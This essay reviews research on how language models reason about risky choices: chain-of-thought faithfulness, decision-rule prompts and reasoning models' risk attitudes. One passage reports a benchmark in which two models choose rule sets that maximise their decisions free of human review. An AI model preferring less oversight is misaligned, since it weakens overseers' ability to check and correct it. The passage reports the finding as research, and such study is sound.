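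They therefore shifted the activations in the direction associated with calling a tool or with not calling one. At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test and the direction. The models often produced reasoning that justified the new decision. In one example, a user asked for a song and the only tool available set the volume. The unaltered model replied that it could not play music, while the altered model's reasoning ended in a decision to set the volume to 100. Only one model could also answer without reasoning, and its decisions were easier to reverse when it reasoned.

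On mathematics, by contrast, at least part of the reasoning clearly affects the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) identifies the point in a solution after which the answer no longer changes. Changing a fifth of the numbers before that point left the final answer the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% for the same change after it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped models after each step and asked for an answer. After the first step, models could correctly answer fewer than 5% of the problems they eventually got right.

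The same work also found that when a model receives a finished chain of reasoning, it mostly copies the answer stated there instead of reworking the steps. Experiments that replace a model's reasoning with an altered version, including those in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, therefore reveal little about how the model originally reached its answer. The answer may change because the altered chain states a different conclusion, or stay the same because the chain still contains the old one.

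Some evidence also favours path dependence. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compare a sound research design with a copy that contains a planted flaw. They often choose the sound design in one order but not in the other. In the order where they succeed, the more capable models' explanations correctly identify the flaw more than 86% of the time. So, at least when the choice is right, the explanation does not just justify a preference for one position. The order appears to affect whether the model detects the flaw. It also affects the reasoning, which is often longer when the sound design comes second.

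Hardly any of these experiments used gambles, but in an additional test in *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B choose between sure amounts and gambles. They altered the model's activations in a direction associated with an emotion such as fear, either throughout its reply or only during the reasoning. In several tasks, altering the activations only during the reasoning shifted the choices about as much as altering them throughout.

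This suggests that what happens during the reasoning affects choices between gambles, but it doesn't show that the written words are responsible. A model's answer depends on both the text of its reasoning and the internal states it computed while writing that text, and the intervention changed those states. Tak and colleagues describe the comparison as initial. It used a single strength of intervention and concerned emotion rather than position.

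An experimenter could test Buchanan and Foster's suggestion with their own portfolios. After a model had reasoned about a pair in one order, the experimenter would swap the options, relabel the reasoning to match, remove its final conclusion, and ask the model to choose. If the model still chose the same portfolio, the reasoning would be determining its choice. If it switched to the portfolio now listed first, the order would be influencing its choice despite the reasoning.

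## Instructions that name the decision rule

Even when a model's reasoning determines its choice, "Let's think step by step" does not specify what to maximise. A model can reason correctly about a gamble and still choose either option, because different decision rules favour different options. Researchers have tried to address this by naming a rule in the prompt. This worked less well than one might expect on models from 2024 and earlier, perhaps partly because of how the instructions were written.

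### The same gamble under different rules

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compare a sure $40 with a 50% chance of $100. A model that maximizes expected value takes the gamble, which has an expected value of $50. Their rule instead uses a concave utility function, u(x) = −e^(−0.01x). Under this rule, the sure $40 has a utility of −0.67 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × (−0.37) + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.68, so the model takes the $40.

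A model that puts safety first, and picks the option with the better worst outcome, also takes the $40, since the gamble may pay nothing. So does a model that imitates a typical person, if that person resembles the median student of 1992, who valued the gamble at $36. These rules agree at $40 but not at other amounts:

| Rule | Smallest sure amount preferred to the gamble |
|---|---|
| Expected value | just over $50 |
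| Utility −e^(−0.01x) | just over $38 |
| Typical student of 1992 | just over $36 |
| Square-root utility | just over $25 |
| Safety first | anything above $0 |

A model could write a correct chain of reasoning for any rule in this table, but not every rule satisfies the four axioms. Expected value and the two concave functions do. Imitating the typical student violates independence because that student distorts probabilities. The strict form of safety first violates continuity because any chance of $0 makes a mixture of $100 and $0 worse than a sure $40, so no mixture of the two is exactly as good as the $40.

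Recent models have reasoned their way to opposite choices. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) presented models with a choice between two sets of rules for their own work. One guaranteed a certain number of decisions per hundred without human review. The other gave even odds of 80 or 10, an average of 45. In sample replies, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol turned down a guaranteed 34 because 45 is more. Claude Opus 5 also calculated the average but accepted a guaranteed 14, reasoning that freedom from review was not something it should maximise.

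When the prompt names no rule, reasoning seems to move models towards expected value. Mikaelson and colleagues asked fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, to choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (an imaginary currency) and sure amounts from 5 to 15. The early models were closer to risk-neutral when they explained their reasoning before answering than when they gave only the answer. Mikaelson and colleagues conjecture that models calculate expected value whenever the format makes it easy. The newest models barely need such a format, and all three sizes of GPT-5.6 had certainty equivalents within half a token of the risk-neutral value of 10.

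Mikaelson and colleagues' realistic scenarios give a reason to expect that naming a rule would make choices more consistent. In some, such as a decision about farm policy, rewording the prompt shifted the models' choices considerably, and most of the shift came from adding "your goal is to maximize X". In others, where a low outcome had a definite consequence such as a bridge closing, choices hardly moved under any rewording, even though they were far from expected value. The researchers tentatively suggest that a model chooses consistently when the situation points to one clear rule, whichever rule it is.

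An instruction to imitate a person is less precise, because the model has to guess how that person would choose. Mikaelson and colleagues told models to estimate a human user's preferences and choose accordingly between a sure amount and a gamble with an expected value of 10 tokens. Kimi K3's certainty equivalent was 9.6 tokens when it chose for itself and 7.8 when it chose for the user, while GPT-5.6 Sol's stayed at 9.5. Models can also be more risk-averse than the people they imitate, as GPT-4o and o1-mini were when they simulated the lottery choices of real survey respondents in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025).

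### The rational investor

Bini and colleagues ran the broadest test of prompts that name expected utility. They gave sixteen questions from psychology to twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the newest from 2024, and collected 100 replies per question from each model. Of the six questions about preferences, three covered parts of prospect theory, and one each covered narrow framing, ambiguity aversion and impatience. The other ten were about beliefs and covered biases such as the gambler's fallacy and base-rate neglect.

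Without any special instruction, the large newer-generation models answered belief questions rationally about 41 percentage points more often than older models did, but they answered preference questions rationally about 23 points less often. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, answered all ten belief questions rationally and gave mostly human-like answers to five of the six preference questions.

Bini and colleagues then added one sentence at the start of the prompt, asking the model to answer as a rational investor would, by applying expected utility. This role priming raised rational answers by 4.3% on preference questions and 3.3% on belief questions. Asking the model to answer as a real-world retail investor lowered rational answers by 3.9% on preference questions and had no clear effect on belief questions.

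These figures are percentage points, although the text prints them with a plain percent sign. They come from probit regressions and are changes in the probability of a rational answer.

The average gain of 4.3 points could come from a few large changes rather than a small improvement in every model. Before the role was added, the share of rational answers was exactly 0% or 100% in 18 of the 24 combinations of the four largest models and six preference questions. All twelve models give 72 combinations, so about three complete switches from irrational to rational would produce the whole gain.

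The statistical evidence is also weaker than one would expect from the number of replies. Bini and colleagues rightly accounted for the dependence between replies to the same question, but this leaves only six groups of replies about preferences. Standard errors calculated from so few groups are often too small. Even with standard errors that may be too small, the gain on belief questions was significant only at the 10% level.

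### A procedure and a warning

Two longer prompts kept the rational-investor sentence and added to it. One set out a procedure in four steps:

1. List every possible level of wealth that a choice could lead to, including existing wealth.
2. Compute the utility of each, using a concave function of total wealth.
3. Weight each utility by its probability.
4. Add up the results.

The model was to repeat this for every option, choose the one with the highest total and show its steps. The other prompt summarised the main findings of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper, including loss aversion and the distortion of probabilities, and told the model to avoid "the mistakes described in prospect theory".

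Bini and colleagues tried both on the three prospect-theory questions and compared them with the rational-investor sentence alone, which had raised rational answers to these questions by about 4 points. The effects, in percentage points, were:

| Added to the role | Rational answers | Human-like answers |
|---|---|---|
| Four-step procedure | −10 (not significant) | +9 (not significant) |
| Summary of prospect theory | −29 | +20 (significant at the 10% level) |

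A fall of 29 percentage points is much larger here than a relative fall of 29%. If half of the answers had been rational with the role alone, the first would leave 21% rational and the second about 36%.

The procedure's estimate has a standard error of about 7 points and rests on just three questions. It gives no sign that the procedure helped, but is compatible with anything from a small benefit to considerable harm. The harm from the summary is much clearer, at roughly 25 points even when measured against the original prompt, without the role.

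### Self-reported analytical thinking

On the preference questions, answers that the models labelled analytical rather than intuitive were about 40 percentage points more likely to be rational, after controlling for model and stated confidence. The rational-investor role raised the share of answers labelled analytical by 11.4 points. The product of these two effects, 0.114 × 40 ≈ 4.6 points, is about as large as the role's whole effect on rational answers. When the regression included the labels and confidence levels, the role's remaining effect was close to zero.

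Bini and colleagues take this as evidence that role priming works through confidence and the type of reasoning. But each reply gave the choice first and the label for its reasoning last, so an "analytical" label doesn't show that the model did any analysis before choosing. The labels therefore don't establish that the role made the models calculate, or that calculating made them rational.

The correlation could arise in other ways. A model may label its answer "analytical" because it matches the textbook one. The words "expected utility" in the prompt may also make a model more likely to choose that label, however it reached its answer. The regressions allowed for differences between models but not between questions. If models are more likely to calculate on questions that are also easier to answer rationally, that would produce the same correlation.

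A better test would use the same role in every prompt and randomly assign the model either to write out the calculation before choosing or to choose immediately. If the role helped only when the model could calculate first, that would be good evidence that it works through the model's reasoning.

### Why the longer prompts failed

Bini and colleagues blame information overload, meaning that too much information, even when useful, can stop a model from answering rationally. They point to a similar result in another of their experiments, where models forecast a series of numbers from a chart. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made fairly accurate short-term forecasts when told only that the series was a stable random process. When the prompt also described the type of equation behind it, their forecasts became more biased. People given the same details in the original study were unaffected.

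This is possible, but neither experiment separates the amount of information from its content. A prompt of equal length about something irrelevant would have helped.

The output format is at least as plausible a cause of the four-step procedure's poor results. The standard template put the choice before the explanation and forbade additional notes or comments. If Bini and colleagues kept it, a model asked to show its steps had to choose before writing any of them, then fit the calculation for every option into an explanation of fewer than 50 words. When Yamin and colleagues asked models to work out expected costs before deciding, the larger models made far fewer errors.

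The procedure also left the utility function and the model's wealth unspecified. This makes no difference in the paired problem about gains and losses, where every strictly concave function favours the sure option. But it can change the answer for bets that mix a gain with a loss, which are the usual test of loss aversion. For example, a model that correctly follows the four steps with a square-root utility function would refuse an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 if its total wealth were $100, but accept it if its wealth were $10,000.

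The summary of prospect theory may instead have failed because its long description of how people choose made those choices more likely, despite the instruction to avoid them. It described people as cautious about gains and risk-seeking about losses, and called this a mistake. One worked example of loss aversion had similarly moved GPT-4 towards caution. Most of the lost rational answers became human-like. The model could have lost some of the others by doing the opposite of what the summary described. In the paired problem, it would then gamble on the gain and accept the sure loss, which Bini and colleagues count as "other", not as rational, under their concave answer key.

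More recent work shows that a model can follow a long, detailed rule without getting confused. Dhoot and colleagues put eight or more first-person statements into the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message) of four open models with 9 to 31 billion parameters. The statements specified the utility function −e^(−αx), with α set to 0.01 per dollar, and instructed the model to write out each probability and utility, add them up and only then state its choice. All four models followed these instructions easily.

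This result counts against overload as a general explanation, but it does not show that the models did the calculation. The test instructions were to think briefly and return only the label of an option. In the main sets of questions, the correct option was also always the safer one, so a model that always chose the safer option would have scored as well as one that did the arithmetic carefully.

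Dhoot and colleagues also trained the models to behave in the same way without the system prompt. Statements of identity such as "I am risk-averse" worked better than conditional procedures on all four models, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse. Although this result comes from training rather than prompting, it resembles Bini and colleagues' finding that a short role helped more than a procedure.

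A fully specified rule can still be a poor one for most purposes. Dhoot and colleagues chose theirs because they wanted AI agents that would settle for modest payments instead of taking large risks to gain resources. A model that applied this rule without error would satisfy every axiom but give nearly anyone terrible advice. It would take a 75% chance of $600 over any sure amount below about $138, which is a recognisable kind of caution, but it would also take a sure $11 over a 10% chance of $100,000.

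### Reasoning trained to predict people

Reasoning can also serve the aim of describing how people choose. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, on choices13k, the same collection of human gambles that Liu and colleagues had used. For each problem, the model wrote twelve chains of reasoning, each ending in a prediction of how many people chose each option. The reward for a prediction was

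R = 1 − |predicted share − actual share|.

If 71% of people chose option B and the model predicted 60%, it received a reward of 0.89. Replies that put the reasoning before the prediction received a small bonus. Training then increased the probability of the chains that scored above the group's average.

The model trained to reason before predicting human choices had a mean squared error of 0.0148 on 1,462 new problems. The same model trained to predict directly, without reasoning, had an error of 0.0144, not a significant difference. Both predicted well compared with a neural network version of prospect theory, which had an error of 0.0204 on this kind of data, though the best specialised network had an error of 0.0113.

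The content of the reasoning is more informative than the score. After training, the model still calculated and compared expected values, but its reasoning also dealt more with psychological factors and biases that might lead people to choose differently. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the human data with choices generated by an expected-value maximiser, the reasoning changed to match those choices. So the model's standard of rationality came from the reward, not from reasoning before answering. In Liu and colleagues' tests, which had no such reward, step-by-step prompting moved the predictions towards expected value.

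### Telling a model what its user wants

When people delegate decisions to a model, the most useful rule to give it is often their own attitude to risk. They can't specify this for every decision in advance, and the model's default applies wherever they haven't. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found that all twelve models tested were risk-averse by default, but the degree varied by developer, so the same vague instruction can produce quite different portfolios.

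In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether users do better by describing their preferences or by showing the model their past choices. They had 267 American adults choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. Each person then made 13 new choices, which the agent had to match. The agent was Claude Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning on, and its choices could determine the person's bonus.

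| What the agent received | Choices matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from those choices | 73% |

Showing earlier choices had a statistically clear but small advantage over written instructions, less than half a choice in 13. Two earlier choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from difficult pairs or from pairs designed to reveal violations of expected utility. Two easy choices were not enough, because nearly everyone answers those the same way.

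The third and fourth rows suggest that the weakness was in what people wrote, since a written description could do about as well as the choices themselves. Claude's descriptions were over six times as long as the human ones and used the words "expected" and "value" far more often. A standard expected-utility model fitted to each person's 13 choices matched 75%, so the agent extracted about as much from the data as a conventional method would.

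People who violated the independence axiom more often were harder to match. Each additional violation lowered the match by 4.1 points for written instructions and 2.6 points for past choices. Ellis and Huang suggest this is because such preferences have more parts to describe. Someone who follows expected utility needs to convey only a utility function, while someone who distorts probabilities must also explain the distortion, and may not be aware of it.

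By this measure, a good agent reproduces even its user's violations of expected utility. A prompt that made the agent more rational could therefore make it less faithful, and the user would have to choose between the two. When one method matched a person's choices better than the other, only 56% of people picked it as the one that represented them better, which is not significantly better than chance.

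Ellis and Huang got similar results from GPT-5.4, except when a person's instructions and past choices favored different lotteries. In those cases, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time.

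## Reasoning learned in training and longer reasoning

Ellis and Huang's agent could reason before choosing even when the prompt didn't ask it to, as reasoning models do. When the odds are stated, these models usually pick the option with the higher expected value, and do so far more reliably than conversational models, which developers tune to follow instructions and chat. It is much less clear that longer reasoning, or an extra request to think step by step, improves their choices further.

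### Twenty models and three pairs of gambles

Ge and colleagues made the broadest comparison of the two kinds of model. They tested seven frontier models, seven open ones and six snapshots of the open Olmo 3 family from different stages of its training. They also recruited 360 people in the United States to choose between the same gambles, which came from three base pairs:

| Option A | Option B | Expected values | Maximiser's choice |
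|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 and $32.64 | A |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 and $3,500 | A |
| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 and $0.80 | B |

Each pair also had a version with losses. Each model answered 324 questions across two option orders, three kinds of requested explanation and nine ways of presenting the odds.

The frontier models fell into two groups. The choices of three reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of the expected-payoff maximiser. The correlations for GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 were below 0.5. Neither group chose much like people, whose choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with the maximiser's. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42 with the human choices. The split persisted under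 resampling of the data and small changes to the prompt's opening words.

A model could score perfectly on the three described pairs without being risk-neutral. A chooser that takes probabilities as stated and values a prize of x dollars at x^a agrees with the maximiser on all three pairs whenever a is between about 0.73 and 1.24. With a near 0.73, it would value a 50% chance of $100 at only about $39, so it would take a sure $45 instead. A perfect score does rule out the square-root chooser (a = 0.5), which prefers the 34% chance of $96 and the sure $3,500.

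The fitted parameters have the same weakness. For GPT-5.1's choices between described gambles, Ge and colleagues report a value exponent of 0.87, which lies outside their 95% confidence interval of 1.28 to 1.35. Exponents of 0.87 and 1.33, each paired with its own fitted probability weighting, predict the same choices on these pairs, so the data can't distinguish between them.

Better evidence comes from the questions that replaced the stated odds with records of past payoffs, because each record gives a slightly different comparison. On these questions, the fitted exponents for the three frontier reasoning models were 0.98 to 1.01, with narrow intervals, so these models seem to have been close to risk-neutral.

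### What mathematical training changes

The open models allow a closer comparison, because some developers release a conversational and a reasoning version of the same model. Ge and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory with a separate measure of determinism for gains and for losses. It works like the scale term in Buchanan and Foster's equation, so a value near zero means almost random choice. The fitting procedure limited every parameter to between 0.01 and 1,000. For described gambles, the results were:

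| Model | Value exponent | Weighting exponent | Determinism, gains | Determinism, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.84 | 0.75 | 57 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.85 | 0.82 | 1,000 | 403 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.94 | 0.85 | 56 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.87 | 0.81 | 726 | 1,000 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.88 | 0.81 | 215 | 121 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.33 | 1.16 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

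In the Qwen pairs, the exponents barely differ, but determinism rises greatly. The change in Olmo's exponents means little, for the reason just given. On this evidence, mathematical training left the models' valuation of the gambles much the same and mainly made them act on it more consistently.

Part of the apparent randomness may be position bias. Ge and colleagues presented every pair in both orders, but the fitted equations have no term for order, so a model that always chose the first option would appear random in the fit. Order strongly affected the conversational models but hardly affected the reasoning models, so the rise in determinism could partly be a fall in position bias. In Buchanan and Foster's appendix, however, a prompt to reason increased position bias in the four small models.

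Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the two groups. But such training also typically leads a model to work through a problem before its visible reply, even when the prompt asks for only "A" or "B". The comparison is therefore partly between models that calculated first and models that did not.

The history of the Olmo models suggests that this matters. According to the paper's appendix, the conversational model was built from the reasoning model as it stood after its first training stage. The conversational model therefore began with some reasoning training, and its choices became less deterministic during later training.

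Tak and colleagues could separate the effect of reasoning learned in training from that of longer reasoning in models that let the user switch reasoning off. Without reasoning, the rate of gambling often hardly changed as the gamble's advantage in expected value grew. With reasoning on, it rose steeply around the point where the gamble became the better bet. In a model such as Qwen3, the switch doesn't change the trained weights, so reasoning at the time of the choice must account for at least some of the difference.

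### When the model sees past outcomes instead of odds

People often choose differently when they learn the odds from experience rather than from a description. To look for a similar difference in models, Ge and colleagues replaced each gamble with a list of 20 or 100 payoffs drawn at random from it. The model read the list and chose, but could not sample the options itself.

A record of 20 payoffs can easily favour the option with the lower expected value. In the first base pair, the two expected values are only 36 cents apart, while the average of 20 draws from either option typically misses its expected value by about $10. Option B will therefore have the higher average in almost half of such records. Ge and colleagues don't specify whether their maximiser uses the payoffs shown or the hidden odds. The high correlations for reasoning models make sense only if it uses the payoffs shown,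 which are also all the model could know.

All seven frontier models became less like the maximiser and more like people when they saw records. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, more noticeable for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and large for the conversational models. The 360 people, by contrast, chose more like the maximiser when they saw records.

Arithmetic may explain part of this difference, but not all of it. A described gamble takes one multiplication per option, while a record of payoffs takes a long count or sum, which a conversational model that answers at once can't write out. Yet the frontier conversational models' choices were closer to the maximiser's with 100 payoffs than with 20, even though there was more to add up.

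Reasoning training helped less in the open models, most of which moved sharply away from the maximiser whether or not they were reasoning models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, almost perfectly deterministic with described gambles, fell to a determinism of 7 for gains and 0.82 for losses. The larger Qwen3-30B-Thinking remained much more deterministic, at 668 and 585. Mathematical training evidently did not guarantee that a small model could work out the odds from a list of payoffs.

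### One sentence of explanation, or a calculation

Ge and colleagues also varied what the models had to write. They told the models to give only "A" or "B", the choice plus one brief sentence of explanation, or the choice plus a brief mathematical explanation.

For most conversational models, a one-sentence explanation moved the choices towards the maximiser's, but a mathematical explanation then often moved them part of the way back. If written reasoning leads to rational choices, the mathematical explanation should have helped most. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception, as both kinds of explanation made its choices less like the maximiser's.

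The reasoning models differed in how much explanations affected their answers, although the paper's abstract calls them insensitive to explanations. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Qwen2.5-Math-7B barely changed their answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the same pattern as the conversational models. Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo-3-32B-Think gave the same answers with a one-sentence explanation as with none, but their answers changed significantly when they had to give a mathematical explanation.

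Ge and colleagues suggest that conversational models lack mathematical training, so asking them for mathematics lengthens their answers without improving their reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' finding that a step-by-step prompt greatly improved how well GPT-4o, also a conversational model, compared expected values.

The order of the choice and the reasoning in the reply is a more likely explanation. Liu and colleagues asked for the reasoning first, whereas Ge and colleagues' instructions mention the choice first and the explanation second. If a conversational model replied in that order, any change in its choices came from the rewording of the prompt, not from the explanation. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment did not separate explaining before the choice from explaining after it. The explanation test is therefore weak evidence about zero-shot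 chain-of-thought prompting.

The mix of questions may also have contributed. With each type of explanation, 96 of a model's 108 questions used records of payoffs, and only 12 stated the odds. If the published comparison weights all the questions equally, it mostly reflects how a model chooses between two long lists when it has to justify the choice with brief mathematics. Miscounting the entries could easily harm the choice more than writing a vague sentence would.

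The 1,024-token limit probably eliminated more replies when the prompt asked for mathematics, particularly from open reasoning models, but the paper doesn't give the number lost under each instruction. With only three base pairs, a changed answer on one of them can change a model's correlation a lot.

### Whether longer reasoning reduces bias

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* tested whether longer reasoning helps more than shorter reasoning. It used 30 short business scenarios, five for each of six biases known from research on people: anchoring, framing, loss aversion, escalation of commitment, availability and confirmation bias. Each scenario had a neutral version and a version designed to trigger the bias. In the anchoring scenarios, for instance, the second version included a number that should not have affected the model's estimate.

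The model answered on a scale of 7 or 11 options. The score for a scenario was

s = k × (average answer with the trigger − average answer without it) / (number of options − 1),

where k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction that people show. A shift from option 5 to option 7 on an 11-point scale, for example, gives a score of 0.2 or −0.2.

The experiment covered seven models from four families and compared reasoning with no reasoning within each family. The cleanest comparisons were for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, where the same model ran with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning could not be switched off in DeepSeek-R1 or the reasoning version of Qwen3, so the experiment compared them with conversational models from the same developers. The reasoning models ran with limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens. Each model answered every version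 of every scenario ten times at each setting, a total of 12,350 calls.

The limits did not work as intended. The average number of thinking tokens that each model used was:

| Model | Limit 1,024 | Limit 4,096 | Limit 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 (reasoning) | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

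Claude stayed within the limits, and its reasoning was never long enough to need the larger ones. The service that routed the calls converted GPT-5.1's limit into an effort setting, and all three limits produced the same amount of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit. The analysis used the measured tokens instead of the requested limits, which would have shown three levels of reasoning for GPT-5.1 when there was only one.

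Reasoning did not reduce bias. GPT-5.1's answers shifted by an average of 0.299 of the scale with reasoning and 0.243 without it, ignoring the direction of the shift. The reasoning models' shifts were slightly larger in all four families, but the pooled difference of 0.031 could well be due to chance (p = 0.157). The shifts did not reliably shrink in any model as it used more tokens.

Anchoring was the only bias that was reliably in the human direction, with an average score of 0.163, or about 1.6 places on an 11-point scale. Framing was reliably in the opposite direction, at −0.336. Loss aversion had the largest average score in magnitude, −0.586, but results varied so much across its five scenarios that the interval included zero. Escalation of commitment and confirmation bias were also opposite to the human direction in every model, but not significantly, and availability had no clear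 effect.

These results seem to contradict those of Ge and colleagues, whose reasoning models chose far more rationally. Part of the disagreement comes from the scoring. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* points out that a risk-neutral maximiser would also show reversed loss aversion in these scenarios. A model that reasoned its way to expected value would therefore get a large negative score, and would be counted as more biased because the comparison uses only the size of the score. Ge and colleagues would score the same behaviour as fully rational.

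The scenarios also differ from gambles because they require estimates that a model can't calculate from the information given. When a gamble's prizes and probabilities are stated, a model can replace its first impression with a calculation. In a business scenario, a model that reasons for longer may keep returning to the misleading number.

An extra condition tested a remedy that takes less compute, in which the prompt told the model to restate all the numbers from the scenario before it answered. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios, but only by 0.015 on average, less than a tenth of the anchoring effect. With so few scenarios, the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). The experiment did not test very long reasoning, since average use per scenario never went much above 3,400 tokens.

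### Reasoning models in human lotteries

Two further experiments compare reasoning and conversational models on gambles designed for people. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* had GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, each play real survey respondents in four cities. The prompt contained the respondent's age, gender, education, income and home city, with instructions to weigh expected income against risk but not to disclose any reasoning. GPT-4o therefore had to answer directly, while o1-mini could still use hidden reasoning before it answered.

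The researchers estimated risk aversion with the utility function u(x) = x^(1−r)/(1−r), where an r of 0 is risk-neutral and 0.5 is the square-root chooser:

| City | Respondents | People | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 64 | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | 997 | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Dhaka | 101 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Nanjing | 145 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

One of the Sydney lotteries paid 20 or 0.5 with equal probability, for an expected value of 10.25. The estimates imply that it was worth about 7.3 to the human respondents, 5.6 to o1-mini and 1.7 to GPT-4o. The reasoning model, o1-mini, was closer to risk neutrality than GPT-4o in every city, although the difference in Dhaka was not significant. It was also closer to the respondents, but this had little to do with imitating them well, because GPT-4o was so cautious that almost any move towards risk neutrality would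 have narrowed the gap. In Hong Kong, o1-mini was less cautious than the respondents it was meant to represent.

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on a betting game called the Cambridge Gambling Task. The player sees ten boxes, some red and some blue, guesses which colour hides a coin, and bets a share of the available points on the guess. The split between colours ranges from 6:4 to 9:1. All five models almost always picked the more common colour, while people did so less often, particularly at 6:4.

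The two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, bet about 90% whatever the split, earned the highest scores and made the most deterministic choices. GPT-4o generally bet less than half, and Gemini 1.5 Pro less than 30%. People bet roughly 25% at 6:4 and raised their bets as the odds improved.

Risk-neutral betting again earns the high scores. If a correct guess wins the amount bet and a wrong one loses it, the largest possible bet wins the most on average whenever the split is better than even. But someone whose utility is the logarithm of their points would bet only 20% at 6:4, 40% at 7:3 and 80% at 9:1. People's bets looked more like this than like a constant 90%, and a logarithmic utility function satisfies all four axioms. People's real mistake was that they sometimes bet on the less likely colour.

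Neither experiment isolates the effect of reasoning, because the reasoning and conversational models also differed in other ways. But in both, as Ge and colleagues also found, models trained to reason bet more like an expected-payoff maximiser, even where people are more cautious.

### Asking a reasoning model to think step by step

A step-by-step prompt could still help a model that already reasons. The most detailed test, *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, used mathematics problems and came from a different group than the study of gambles. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) added "Let's think step by step" to questions for seven open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Across six sets of problems, accuracy rose in 28 of the 42 combinations of model and problem set, stayed the same in seven and fell in seven.

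Some of the changes were large. The 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 improved from 42.3% to 75.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The 8-billion-parameter version fell from 36.7% to 3.3%, or from eleven correct answers to one, on a set of 30 harder problems.

The gains probably came from a fault in these early models. Without the prompt, they often wrote fewer than 30 tokens of thinking, so the prompt may have helped by making them reason at all. Models that reason more reliably have less to gain from it, which would explain why *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* found only marginal benefits a year later.

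For gambles, the best evidence on recent models comes from Mikaelson and colleagues. They tested fifteen OpenAI models with built-in reasoning switched off, so any reasoning had to appear in the reply. For the full-size models, the average certainty equivalent of a 50% chance of 20 tokens rose from 7.57 in GPT-4.1 to 9.29 in GPT-5.1 and 9.49 in GPT-5.6. The GPT-5.6 figure is what a risk-neutral model would get if it took the sure amount in a tie, because it would switch from the gamble to the sure amount between 9 and 10 tokens. The increase was less steady among smaller models. GPT-4.1 mini was already at 10.02, for example, while the later GPT-5.4 nano was at only 7.06.

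By GPT-5.6, there were almost no errors left on this simple gamble for a step-by-step prompt to correct. The experiment can't show whether the newer models calculate without writing out the steps or have learned the usual answer to such questions.

Mikaelson and colleagues did not test a request to reason on the newest models from several developers, because some of them cannot switch reasoning off. They did measure how far other changes to the prompt moved the same choice. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, swapping the order of the options made no difference. For Claude Opus 5, it moved the certainty equivalent by 0.95 tokens, and showing all the sure amounts together instead of one at a time moved it by 1.46. Training a model to reason therefore does not always remove sensitivity to order. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but its scores measure variation,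 so a high score means the opposite.)

Other recent models also follow expected value closely. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5 chose the better option at least 90% of the time, as did GPT-5.2.

In another test, Mikaelson and colleagues came close to repeating Ross and colleagues' GPT-4 experiment with late-2026 models. Each gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, with equal probability, and the expected values ranged from $10 to $10 million. The prompt stated the expected value, and this time it clearly required the model to explain its reasoning before accepting or rejecting a sure amount.

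Reasoning with the expected value in view did not make the frontier models risk-neutral. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral at $10 but gave up about 8% of the expected value for certainty at $10 million. Over the same range, the share given up rose from about 5% to 15% for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. Two weaker open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to neutral throughout, so the results don't fit a simple ranking from cautious older models to risk-neutral newer ones.

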